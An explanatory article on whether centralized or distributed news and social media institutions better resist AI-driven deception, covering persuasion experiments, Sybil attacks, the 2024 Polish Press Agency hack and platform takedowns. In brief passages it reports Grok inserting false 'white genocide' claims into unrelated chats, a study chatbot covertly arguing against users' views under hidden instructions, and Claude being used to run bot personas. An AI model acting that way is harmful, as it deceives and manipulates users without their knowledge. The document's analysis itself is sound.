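# Are centralized or distributed information institutions more resilient to automated deception?

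## The question, the terms and the two main arguments

People learn most of what they know about events outside their own lives from institutions that gather, check and pass on information, such as news agencies, newspapers, social media platforms and, more recently, AI chatbots. In a centralized institution, such as a national news agency with a single editing desk, one organization makes the decisions for everyone who relies on it. In a distributed institution, such as a federated network of separately run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol, many people or organizations decide separately.

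A centralized institution can block an impostor everywhere at once, but an impostor who does get in immediately reaches its whole audience. In a distributed system of many separate organizations, an impostor will usually get into some but seldom all. Resilience here means the ability to limit, detect and recover from deception. Which design is more resilient depends on how often each lets falsehoods through, how far those falsehoods then spread, and whether the separate organizations are actually independent of one another.

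Automated deception is the use of software, including AI models, to produce or spread misleading content or to run fake identities at scale. It can have no political aim, as when someone sells thousands of machine-written product reviews. It overlaps with two other terms. An influence operation is an organized, usually covert effort to shift public opinion or debate, and it can be run without automation, for example by paid commenters. Coordinated inauthentic behavior is the coordinated use of accounts or sites while hiding who runs them or that they are connected.

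### What AI changes

Deceiving people at scale used to require many employees. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake American personas, had a team of 400 who at their height published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person each week. The material may have reached 126 million Facebook users, but reach on that scale is a poor guide to influence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that one percent of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content on that platform, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

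AI cuts the labor needed to produce each piece of deceptive content. Some of the best direct evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from a few partisan sites and changed little beyond the outlet's name. After that, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with a slant they chose. They also used a model to score which stories were worth taking. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analyzed 22,889 of the site's articles in *Generative propaganda* and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the period before AI. The range of topics widened, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. The researchers acknowledge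 that other things inside the operation may have changed in the same weeks. GPT-3 is a weak model by 2026 standards, though, and newer tools would probably raise output further.

Fake accounts are cheap as well. Platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices over one year of $0.08 per verification in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply, the average was $4.93. These prices understate the cost of a working account because some codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid $0.26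 per attempt with no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second.

A fake account is more useful if it behaves like the same person from week to week, but managing this by hand across hundreds of accounts is laborious. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small language models on ordinary hardware can keep up a coherent political persona, and that the persona's design explained the output better than the choice of model. When the personas had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content. Commercial operators already use language models to run fake accounts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to run more than 100 bot accounts for paying clients and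 reach tens of thousands of real accounts.

Campaigns of this sort are harder to catch by searching for identical posts because a model can phrase one message in many ways, as *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) points out. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a shift from periodic bursts of propaganda toward systems that keep acting over time. Schroeder and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, groups of agents with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt toward a shared goal. But Olejnik notes that the consistency that makes a persona convincing also gives defenders a signature to look for.

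### How strong the measured effects are

Two studies from 2026 measured AI persuasion, and at first sight their results conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid preparation and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI models moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity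 Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it gave. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. The effects also faded, and among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9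 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for everyday tasks, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. For a randomly chosen group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of a proposal for $1,500 a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Another group had one openly persuasive chat at the end, which moved opinion by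 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Part of the gap comes from exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the message, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create openings. But the people it did reach moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is also weaker than a sustained argument. Users in the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. The design probably overstates the effect of stealth persuasion in one respect, because few Americans hold firm views on basic income, which should have made them easier to move. It probably also understates what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and a company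 could also change its training.

The two results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive a conversation is once it starts, and Velez and colleagues measured how rarely persuasive conversations start in ordinary use. Exposure is scarcer than persuasive force, and it is the one that a news desk, a ranking system or a moderator controls. Neither experiment covers the simplest deception, a false report of an event from a source that readers already trust, which needs no argument or repeated contact.

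### Four questions inside the word "centralized"

One institution can be centralized in one respect and distributed in another. Jeong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks*, make the case for social networks, where they look separately at who holds profiles, posts, interactions and community rules. On Mastodon, a federated network, a user's home server keeps both the profile and the original copy of every post. Bluesky gives each user an identifier that stays the same when the user moves to another server. People call both networks decentralized, but they have spread out different things. For deception, four questions matter:

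- **Who supplies the material?** This may be a payroll of reporters or anyone with an account. Planted stories and flooding attack the supply.
- **Who checks it?** Editors, paid moderators, volunteers and software all do this work. Attackers get past checkers by fooling them or, where anyone may become a checker, by joining them.
- **Who decides what people see?** Somebody controls the front page, the ranking formula or the publish button. A stolen password is enough to attack this stage, and the attacker can then skip the checkers altogether.
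- **Who can audit the result?** Outsiders may be able to inspect the decisions and the data behind them, or they may have to take the institution's word.

Community Notes, the system on X in which users write short corrections to posts, is centralized in some ways and distributed in others, but each of the four questions has a single answer. Users supply the notes, and other users check them by rating them. A single algorithm run by X decides which notes appear, and it favors notes with support from people who usually disagree. Anyone can audit the algorithm, because X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, used that public material to estimate how few coordinated ratings could push a poor note into view.

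### Five measures of resilience

Resilience also needs breaking down before anyone can compare a news agency with a federated network. Five quantities cover most of it.

1. **The attacker's cost per success.** This is everything the attacker spends, divided by the number of deceptions that get through, so that failures count. The price of a fake account is one input.
2. **Time to detection.** The clock runs from first publication until somebody in a position to act recognizes the deception.
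3. **Exposure before correction.** This is the number of people who see the material before the correction goes out. A deception that lasts a month in an empty corner of the internet can do less harm than one that lasts ten minutes on a national newswire.
4. **The share of the audience that one breach can reach.** Unlike exposure, this is a property of the design. It sets the worst case before any attack has happened.
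5. **Recovery.** An institution recovers when it has closed the way in, resumed normal service and got the correction to the people who saw the falsehood.

An institution can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. An agency that withdraws a false report within minutes scores well on detection, but all its clients may already have received it. Outsiders can rarely find all five measures for the same incident, because only the attacker knows the cost, and the time of discovery is in the institution's logs.

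### The argument for chokepoints

A chokepoint is a place through which most material must pass, so whoever controls it can stop or alter the flow. It helps defenders first by letting them see most of the activity. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detecting coordinated inauthentic behavior generally depends on finding accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. The operator of a large platform can compare millions of accounts, while the administrator of a small server who sees only two accounts from a network of two hundred has almost nothing to compare. A large organization can also pay specialists to look for these operations full time, and when they find one, a single decision removes it everywhere on the platform.

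Theoretical support comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which concerns peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central server. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to outvote or outnumber the real ones. Douceur examined how a participant who knows the others only through their messages could tell whether two identities belong to different parties, and showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network can meet.

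The proof shows how each alternative to a central authority fails. A participant can test newcomers directly or trust others who have tested them. A direct test must be a task that one party could not perform for two identities at once, such as solving a computing puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants, and ρ may be large in a large network, where some members have far better machines than others. All identities must also be tested at the same moment, because an attacker who faces the tests one after another can reuse the same machine and present any number of identities.

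Trusting others fares no better. Suppose that participants accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. An attacker who has gained *q* identities can have them vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak machine gains ground if the honest participants do not all run their tests at the same time. The attacker divides the set of honest participants, *C*, into groups of *q* and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity collects *q* honest vouchers, and the attacker ends up with

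*g* = ⌊|*C*| / *q*⌋

identities, where |*C*| is the number of honest participants and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 honest participants and a rule of 50 vouchers, one machine becomes 20 participants. If the system could function with a third of its identities hostile, it can now function with only one participant in sixty hostile.

The result is a limited argument for centralized news and social media because it concerns only who is speaking. An authority that allowed exactly one account per person would not stop real people from spreading falsehoods. *IO Factory* describes "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts deliver AI content shaped centrally by someone else. Those accounts would pass any identity check. Douceur also assumes that participants do not know each other in person, so a small server whose members have met can keep out fake accounts better than the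 proof suggests.

A network of strangers needs a central authority to keep out fake identities, but one that checks badly hardly helps. Platforms that ask for a phone number use the mobile carriers as a central identity authority. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge research, calls this dependence on phone numbers and SIM cards a "choke point" for studying the trade in fake accounts. Faking a phone verification costs about fifty times as much in Japan as in the UK, and it costs cents in most of the countries for which Cambridge quotes prices.

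### The argument that chokepoints are single points of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose breach or bad decision makes the whole system fail. Albert, Jeong and Barabási's *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000) is the classic study of such parts in networks. It compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had randomly placed links, so most nodes had roughly the same number. The other was a "scale-free" network, in which new nodes tended to attach to nodes that already had many links, producing a few very well-connected hubs. The researchers deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

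Random failures barely affected the hub network. Deleting 5% of its nodes at random left the path length unchanged, because nearly all the deleted nodes had few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled the path length, and deleting about 18% in this way broke the network into fragments. In the evenly linked network, deleting nodes at random had about the same effect as deleting the most linked ones first. A map of the internet from the time, with 6,209 nodes, behaved like the hub network. Losing a random 2.5% of its nodes did no harm, but losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the path length. No single organization runs the internet, yet its wiring had chokepoints, so independent ownership of the parts does not guarantee a distributed system.

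Albert and colleagues deleted hubs, which is equivalent to a blackout, but someone who wants to deceive would rather keep a hub running and use it. Another of their findings is more relevant to deception. In a pair of networks with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to more than 60% of the nodes in the hub network but only 27% in the evenly linked one. An attacker who captured those five hubs could reach most of the hub network in one step, over connections that the other nodes already relied on.

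A chokepoint can also fail without being captured from outside. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers questions for users of X, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims reached Grok's users without any attacker having to win them over one at a time.

### How the two arguments trade off

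A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both arguments can be right at once. Suppose a country gets its news from one outlet, a false story has a 1% chance of getting past the outlet's editors, and people believe what their outlet reports. Now suppose five smaller outlets replace it, each with a fifth of the audience. They have fewer staff, so the story has a 10% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others.

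On average the single outlet leaves 1% of the public deceived and the five outlets leave 10%, which is ten times worse. The chance that the whole public believes the story is 1% with the single outlet. With the five it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 0.001%, which is a thousand times better.

This advantage depends entirely on the outlets failing independently. A common-cause failure happens when several seemingly independent parts fail together because they share a source, a tool or a weakness. Suppose the five outlets buy some of their reports from the same supplier, and 2% of the time the false story comes in that way and gets past all of them. The chance that the whole public believes it becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 2%, twice the figure for the single outlet. The average share of the public deceived rises only from 10% to 11.8%, so anyone who tracked only the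 average would miss the much larger increase in the chance that everyone is deceived.

| | Average share of the public deceived | Chance that at least one outlet runs the story | Chance that most of the public believes it | Chance that the whole public believes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five independent outlets | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five outlets with a shared supplier | 11.8% | 42% | 2.8% | 2% |

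The column for "most of the public" matters when deceiving a majority is enough to do the damage, as in an election. In that column, five independent outlets are hardly better than a single one, and five outlets that share a supplier are nearly three times worse than a single one.

Cheap attempts widen these gaps. If an attacker can try 100 different stories, and the editors learn nothing between one and the next, the chance of deceiving the whole public at least once is 63% with the single outlet, 0.1% with five independent outlets and 87% with five that share a supplier. The falling cost of text and accounts matters most here, because an attacker who can afford hundreds of tries is much more likely to succeed than one who can afford only one or two.

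The model leaves out one advantage that the five outlets have over the single outlet. When one of the five runs a false story, the others can contradict it, which should shorten the time to detection and help recovery. That advantage also shrinks when the outlets share a supplier, because the rivals are then repeating the same report.

News has long had shared suppliers of this kind. Many outlets republish reports from news agencies, also called wire services, so five newspapers that print the same agency report have one source among them. An attacker who plants a false report at the agency does not have to fool an editor at any of the five.

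## A hijacked news agency: the false mobilization reports of May 2024

A news agency collects reports in one newsroom and sells them as a continuous feed, called "the wire", to newspapers, broadcasters, websites, banks and government offices. Each report, or dispatch, arrives in the subscriber's editing system with a headline, a time and a priority that distinguishes urgent dispatches from routine ones. An editor may then read it and decide whether to run it, but some websites publish parts of the feed automatically, without anyone there reading the dispatches first. A news agency therefore centralizes the supply of news and most of the checking, while subscribers decide what to publish unless they have automated that decision.

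An agency cannot delete a story from its subscribers' pages, so it sends them a notice. A correction fixes a detail, while a kill notice, which the Polish agency calls an annulment, tells subscribers to take the story down and not use it again. The notice goes to every subscriber at once through the same feed as the original. It does not reach readers who have already seen the story, and a website that publishes automatically may need a person to take the story down.

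Agencies also withdraw their own mistakes, which can take longer to discover than a hack. In November 2022, the Associated Press (AP) reported a Russian strike on Poland based on an anonymous source. By the next day, the agency had replaced the online story with a correction note because the missiles had most likely come from Ukrainian air defense, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. The AP had to do more reporting to learn that its source was wrong, whereas an agency can recognize a hacked dispatch at once because none of its staff wrote it.

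### The afternoon of 31 May

The Polish Press Agency (PAP) is Poland's state-owned national news agency. At 2:00 p.m. on Friday, 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European Parliament election, a dispatch marked "urgent" appeared in its service. According to the dispatch, Prime Minister Donald Tusk had announced that a partial mobilization would start on 1 July, and that 200,000 people, including civilians, would be called up and sent to Ukraine. Notes from Poland (2024), an English-language news site, points out that recent press reports had suggested Poland might be among the NATO countries considering sending troops to Ukraine, and that the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had said that same week that the government should not rule it out.

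Sources disagree about how long the first dispatch stayed up. An AP report carried in The Independent, *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men was likely* (2024), says PAP withdrew it after eight minutes. TVP World's *Poland's press agency targeted by hackers, all points to Russia* gives two minutes. PAP said only that it had withdrawn the text immediately. The agency may have removed the dispatch from its website after two minutes and notified subscribers after eight, but neither account makes that distinction.

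At about 2:15, Jan Grabiec, the head of Tusk's office, wrote on X that the report was untrue. BECID's *The Polish Prime Minister did not announce the mobilization* (2024), an Estonian fact check, puts the agency's denial at the same time. However, the denial it quotes mentions two false reports, so it must have been written after the second one, and PAP's first denial was probably shorter.

The second dispatch appeared at 2:20 with the same story. By then the agency had annulled the first one and the government had publicly denied it, yet the attackers could still publish. PAP annulled the second dispatch too. Later that afternoon its two leaders, Marek Błoński and Wojciech Tumidalski, announced in a joint statement that the agency had identified and blocked the path by which the false report had entered the service (PAP, 2024).

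PAP detected the false report very quickly but recovered less well, because it withdrew the first text before shutting the attackers out. A more patient attacker could have used those twenty minutes to send out, for example, a false "correction" confirming the first report. Exposure is harder to judge because none of these accounts includes the number of subscribers that ran the story or the number of people who read it.

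### What the attackers used, and who they were

The next day the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the attackers had prepared over an extended period and had used malware to get into the accounts of one PAP employee (PAP, 2024). The malware captured passwords, which the attackers later used to publish the false text. The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency* (2024) adds that the malware had infected the employee's device. By this account, the attackers did not have to fool PAP's editors, because a stolen login let them publish.

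CSIRT GOV, the government's computer emergency team run by the head of the Internal Security Agency, describes the entry differently in its *Raport o stanie bezpieczeństwa cyberprzestrzeni RP* (2025). It classified the attack as the exploitation of an application open to the internet, a label that usually suggests a software flaw rather than a stolen password. The two accounts may still be compatible, because the same report also applies that label to password-guessing attacks on remote-access services. The difference matters to other news agencies because patching software would not have stopped someone with a valid password, while a second login step might have.

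Polish leaders blamed Russia within hours. Tusk linked the attack to the election, and Gawkowski said that everything pointed to Russia. Jacek Dobrzyński, a spokesman for the minister who coordinates the special services, was a little more careful, calling it most likely a Russian disinformation operation in Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024). The Russian embassy told Reuters that it was not aware of the incident. Outside experts quoted by TVP Info (2024) cited the content of the dispatch, the method and the timing, all of which fit Russian interests.

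This evidence is circumstantial, and the later official findings are more cautious than the first statements. On 29 June, Warsaw prosecutors announced an investigation into disinformation on behalf of foreign intelligence, an offense that carries at least eight years in prison, and assigned it to the Internal Security Agency. In its report, CSIRT GOV said only that the attack may fit the pattern of state-sponsored information operations, and discussed it under "other sponsored activity" rather than in the sections on named groups such as APT28, a hacking group with Russian links. CSIRT GOV also judged that the effects had been limited and that similar attacks were likely.

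### Why the report did not spread further

Both PAP and Gawkowski thanked journalists at other outlets for helping to stop the story. Journalists who received the dispatch had good reasons to doubt it. A mobilization of 200,000 people would normally come with a televised announcement, and the AP described the text as "unprofessional-looking". Any political reporter could also check the story with a phone call.

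The subscribers were therefore a second, distributed layer of checking behind the central one. The model in the previous section left this layer out by assuming that no subscriber would catch a false story from a shared supplier. But subscribers check most carefully when a claim is extraordinary. A false inflation figure or a small change to a minister's words would attract much less attention, and an attacker who wanted to do lasting damage might prefer such a lie. Subscribers that publish the feed automatically provide no second check.

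A Czech case from five weeks earlier shows how separate publishing systems can limit the reach of a breach. On 23 April 2024 an attacker broke into a publishing account at the Czech News Agency (CTK) and posted two invented stories, in Czech and English. One claimed that Czech counterintelligence had prevented an attempt to assassinate Slovakia's president-elect, Peter Pellegrini, and the other was a statement about it attributed to the foreign minister. The stories appeared on the agency's public news site, České noviny, and as alerts on its mobile app. CTK (2024) stressed that they did not enter the agency's client feed. The stolen account belonged to the website's publishing system, and the public site carries only about 15% of the agency's output.

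The attacker could thus deceive visitors to one website, but could not put the false story into other newsrooms' editing systems. In Warsaw, the false dispatch entered PAP's news service itself. The Czech agency was no better at keeping intruders out, but this intrusion could do less damage.

Neither withdrawal could reach everyone who had heard the story. On the day of the PAP attack, a Facebook user in Estonia posted that Poland was rumored to be mobilizing 200,000 men and that the news had briefly been on the Polish agency's website. The user took its removal as a sign that the authorities did not want to cause panic. The user also speculated that the Baltic states had a similar plan and that the head of the Estonian Defence Forces, Martin Herem, was resigning to avoid it. Herem denied both claims to BECID's fact-checkers. A deleted page doesn't explain why it is gone, so anyone who missed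 the agency's denial can read the deletion as a cover-up. A notice in its place, saying that hackers had written the story, would have made the removal harder for the Estonian user to interpret that way.

### Two older breaches

A similar attack had hit the AP eleven years earlier through a different channel, its main Twitter account. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the account to report two explosions at the White House and say that President Obama was injured. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 140 points, about 1%, and S&P 500 companies lost some $136 billion in market value. Both recovered within minutes. AP staff quickly said on other channels that the account had been hacked, Twitter suspended it, and the White House spokesman told reporters that the president was fine.

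The attackers never touched the AP's wire, which helped the correction because the agency still had a trusted channel that contradicted the tweet. But the recovery in share prices did not undo the trades that people and trading software had already made, so investors who sold at the bottom still lost money.

The attack on the Qatar News Agency had far more serious consequences. Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the agency's website published remarks attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, that praised Iran and Hamas and included other statements likely to anger Qatar's neighbors. Qatar said that hackers had broken into the agency and that the emir had said none of it, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting the remarks as genuine. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties and transport links with Qatar, beginning a boycott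 that lasted until January 2021. In July 2017 the Washington Post reported that, according to US intelligence officials, the Emirati government had arranged the hack, but the UAE denied it.

The speed of the denial cannot explain the difference, since Qatar responded the same night. Part of the explanation is that the other false reports were easier to check. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded, and a Polish mobilization would have left traces in every town. Outsiders could not check by looking whether Qatar's ruler had made the reported remarks, or whether they matched his real opinions. The source of the denial also mattered, because Qatar's state news agency in effect spoke for the government, which was the party accused.

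PAP was also a state agency, and a politically contested one. Tusk's government had taken over the state media in December 2023 and put them into liquidation, and the opposition leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, used the attack to criticize that decision. But his party's former spokesman, Radosław Fogiel, demanded information about "this attack", which shows he accepted that the dispatch was false. Even the government's strongest domestic opponents therefore did not dispute the correction. In the Gulf, the governments that rejected Qatar's denial had long-standing disputes with it over Iran, Islamist movements and the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and the false remarks supported their case. They might have broken with Qatar anyway, so the hack may have been the occasion for the boycott and not its cause.

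A correction from a central institution works when the audience still trusts that institution, or when other people the audience trusts can confirm it. Good security at the agency cannot provide that trust or confirmation once the false story is out.

### What AI would change

None of the attacks on the four agencies needed AI. Each required control of an account or a publishing system and a few sentences that anyone could have written. Generating the text automatically would hardly have reduced the attackers' work, because the hard part was getting in. Publishing also revealed the PAP attackers' access, and the agency closed it the same afternoon. An attacker with one stolen login can publish only a handful of dispatches, however many a model could write.

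AI could still improve three parts of such an attack, starting with the text. The hacker who attacked the Czech agency made a mistake in Pellegrini's name, according to The Slovak Spectator (2024), and the AP noticed the poor presentation of the Polish dispatch. A current language model would make neither error, and with a few hundred real dispatches as examples it could reproduce an agency's house style, so subscribers would lose the easiest warning sign.

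AI can also make systems easier to break into. CSIRT GOV warned that open-source tools and AI let attackers survey a target's systems continuously and find weaknesses in its software. It also found that attackers were successfully exploiting flaws sooner after they were disclosed.

The third is corroboration, which could matter most. In May 2024, a subscriber who looked for a second source on the mobilization found only denials. An attacker could now prepare fake supporting evidence in advance, such as a video of the prime minister, photographs of call-up papers and accounts from supposed recipients. Journalists who checked the dispatch against social media would then find apparent confirmation, all of it from the attacker.

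Something close to that supporting half appeared in September 2026, without a hijacked agency. On 5 September, Wirtualna Polska's *Rosyjska propaganda straszy Polską. Fałszywe karty mobilizacyjne w sieci* (2026) described a sharp rise in claims on the Russian internet that Poland was sending out call-up cards on a mass scale. Six days later the defense ministry warned the public of false and manipulated information about the cards. Starużyk's *Czy to początek powszechnej mobilizacji?* (2026) reported that some of the images of call-up documents were AI-generated. The ministry urged caution and explained how the real procedures work.

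This version of the rumor did not carry a news agency's name, so each image had to be convincing on its own. It was also harder to withdraw. PAP could annul a dispatch for all its subscribers with one notice, but nobody could recall images that many accounts had already posted. The ministry could only publish a warning and hope that it reached the same people.

### How agencies check what they send

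News agencies receive much outside material, including amateur video, official handouts and freelance photographs, and they now also have to watch for invented reporters and fake local news sites. Under the AP's generative AI standards, published in August 2023, staff must treat the output of generative tools as unvetted source material and may not use these tools to add or remove elements in photos, video or audio. The agency does not distribute AI-generated images it suspects of falsely depicting reality, unless the image is the subject of the story and the caption labels it clearly. To check incoming material, journalists trace its original source, run reverse image searches to find earlier copies, and look for other outlets with the same information.

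These checks can fail when the source seems beyond suspicion. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her children, and the main international agencies distributed it. Within hours the AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images had all told clients to stop using it, because details such as Princess Charlotte's sleeve showed signs of editing. Catherine apologized the next day, saying she had been experimenting with editing. This was ordinary manipulation that required neither a hack nor AI. Several competing agencies had let the picture through because they all trusted the same supplier, which is a common-cause failure. Competition then helped, since each agency had its own reason to examine the picture. Agence France-Presse's global news director later said the agency no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source.

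Camera makers and news organizations have also developed a way for cameras to attach a cryptographic signature to a photo at the moment of capture. Editing software can then record each change, so an editor who receives the file can see whether anyone has altered it and how. The signature cannot rule out a staged scene, and a missing signature proves little because most cameras do not yet add one.

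None of these checks on incoming photos and text would have stopped the PAP attack, because the attackers sent false reports out through the agency's own service. The relevant defenses are a second login step, separate systems for the public website and the client feed, and a rule that a second person must approve any urgent dispatch. The approval rule would delay an agency's most important stories by seconds, when subscribers pay it to be first, but one stolen password would no longer be enough to publish an urgent dispatch.

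Since the attack, Polish institutions have responded to disinformation with both shared projects and advice for individual newsrooms. In May 2026 PAP, Polish Television and Polish Radio signed a letter of intent for a joint project against disinformation, "Sprawdzam to" ("I'm checking it") (TVP Info, 2026). Pooling the work lets the three newsrooms check more than each could alone, but a mistake by the shared team could then appear in all three. A month later, the cybersecurity institute NASK published a security guide for journalists, *Przewodnik po cyberbezpieczeństwie i sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), which warns that attackers can use hijacked media channels for disinformation and that small local newsrooms are often easy targets because they have few resources for security.

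## Large platforms: what they remove and what an outside test found

The Polish Press Agency could recognize the false mobilization report at once because its staff knew they had not written it. Social media companies cannot check posts this way, because anyone can open an account on Facebook, YouTube or X. The supply of material is therefore widely distributed, but each company's own staff and software check it, the company decides what stays up, and outsiders can audit only what the company lets them see.

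### How a platform finds a hidden network

Investigators often start with one suspicious account or an outside tip, then look for other accounts that share something with it. Renée DiResta, a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that some signals are visible only to platforms, including IP addresses (the network addresses from which people connect), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts.

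Each signal is weak alone, since students in one dormitory may share an IP address, as may strangers using the same VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Signals are much stronger in combination. If forty accounts claim to belong to voters in different American states, but log in from the same six phones and all stop posting on the same foreign public holidays, one group almost certainly runs them all. Investigators can then look for other accounts that have used those phones, and repeat the search with whatever they find.

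The company must also decide how similar accounts must be to count as a network. With a low threshold it will suspend real people, such as campaign volunteers who post the same slogans from one office, and with a high one it will miss careful operators. Once the company identifies a network, it removes all the accounts at once.

Attribution, or working out who is behind a network, is a separate and harder step. DiResta notes that technical signals might convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the Chinese government directs it. Companies can remove a network without settling this, because hiding who runs the accounts already breaks their rules. In Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), 31 of the 60 entries for May give no country of origin.

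An Iranian network found by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows both the strength of this method and its main limitation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes "creator" accounts that posed as people such as political scientists and criticized Israel and US foreign policy, and "amplifier" accounts that spread their posts. The Record reports that Meta found the network through coordinated behavior across accounts and links to earlier Iranian influence activity, and removed about 300 accounts and pages. Meta caught the network within months of its arrival on Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, but it had been running since 2024 on X, where Meta could not see the logins.

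Companies partly make up for this by sharing leads. Google credits Meta with a tip about two websites that promoted a Hungarian candidate, and credits the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, a research group in Washington, with tips about pro-Russian sites in Bulgarian and Romanian. The lab has no access to login data, but it can follow an operation across platforms.

### What the companies report removing

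Google publishes a quarterly bulletin that describes each campaign in a sentence or two. In the second quarter of 2025 it removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts, including more than 7,700 channels that it linked to China. According to the 2026 bulletin, Google removed 1,763 channels belonging to one long-running Chinese network in April and another 5,090 in May, about 60% of all the channels it terminated that month. Most other entries are far smaller, and many concern domestic politics. Google removed 157 channels run from the United States that supported one US party and criticized another, and 818 channels that praised Azerbaijan and attacked Armenia.

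In its March 2026 threat report, Meta names Russia, Iran and China as the three largest sources of foreign influence operations. Besides the Iranian network, Meta removed a Russian one that posed as grassroots African news outlets and used AI-generated content, and a Chinese one that invited people in Taiwan to submit grievances about domestic affairs. A second Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijanis, had 367 Facebook accounts, three pages and 360 Instagram accounts (Novruz, 2026, *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*). A domestic Pakistani network used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic video. These account numbers are tiny compared with the 10.9 million accounts Meta removed in 2025 for links to scam centers.

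X's announcements in 2026 covered more accounts but gave less detail. In July, it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). On 27 August, its Global Government Affairs account announced that its safety team had found a Chinese "bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts". About 200 of these had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming for example that data centers raise household electricity bills. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or the activity of the other accounts.

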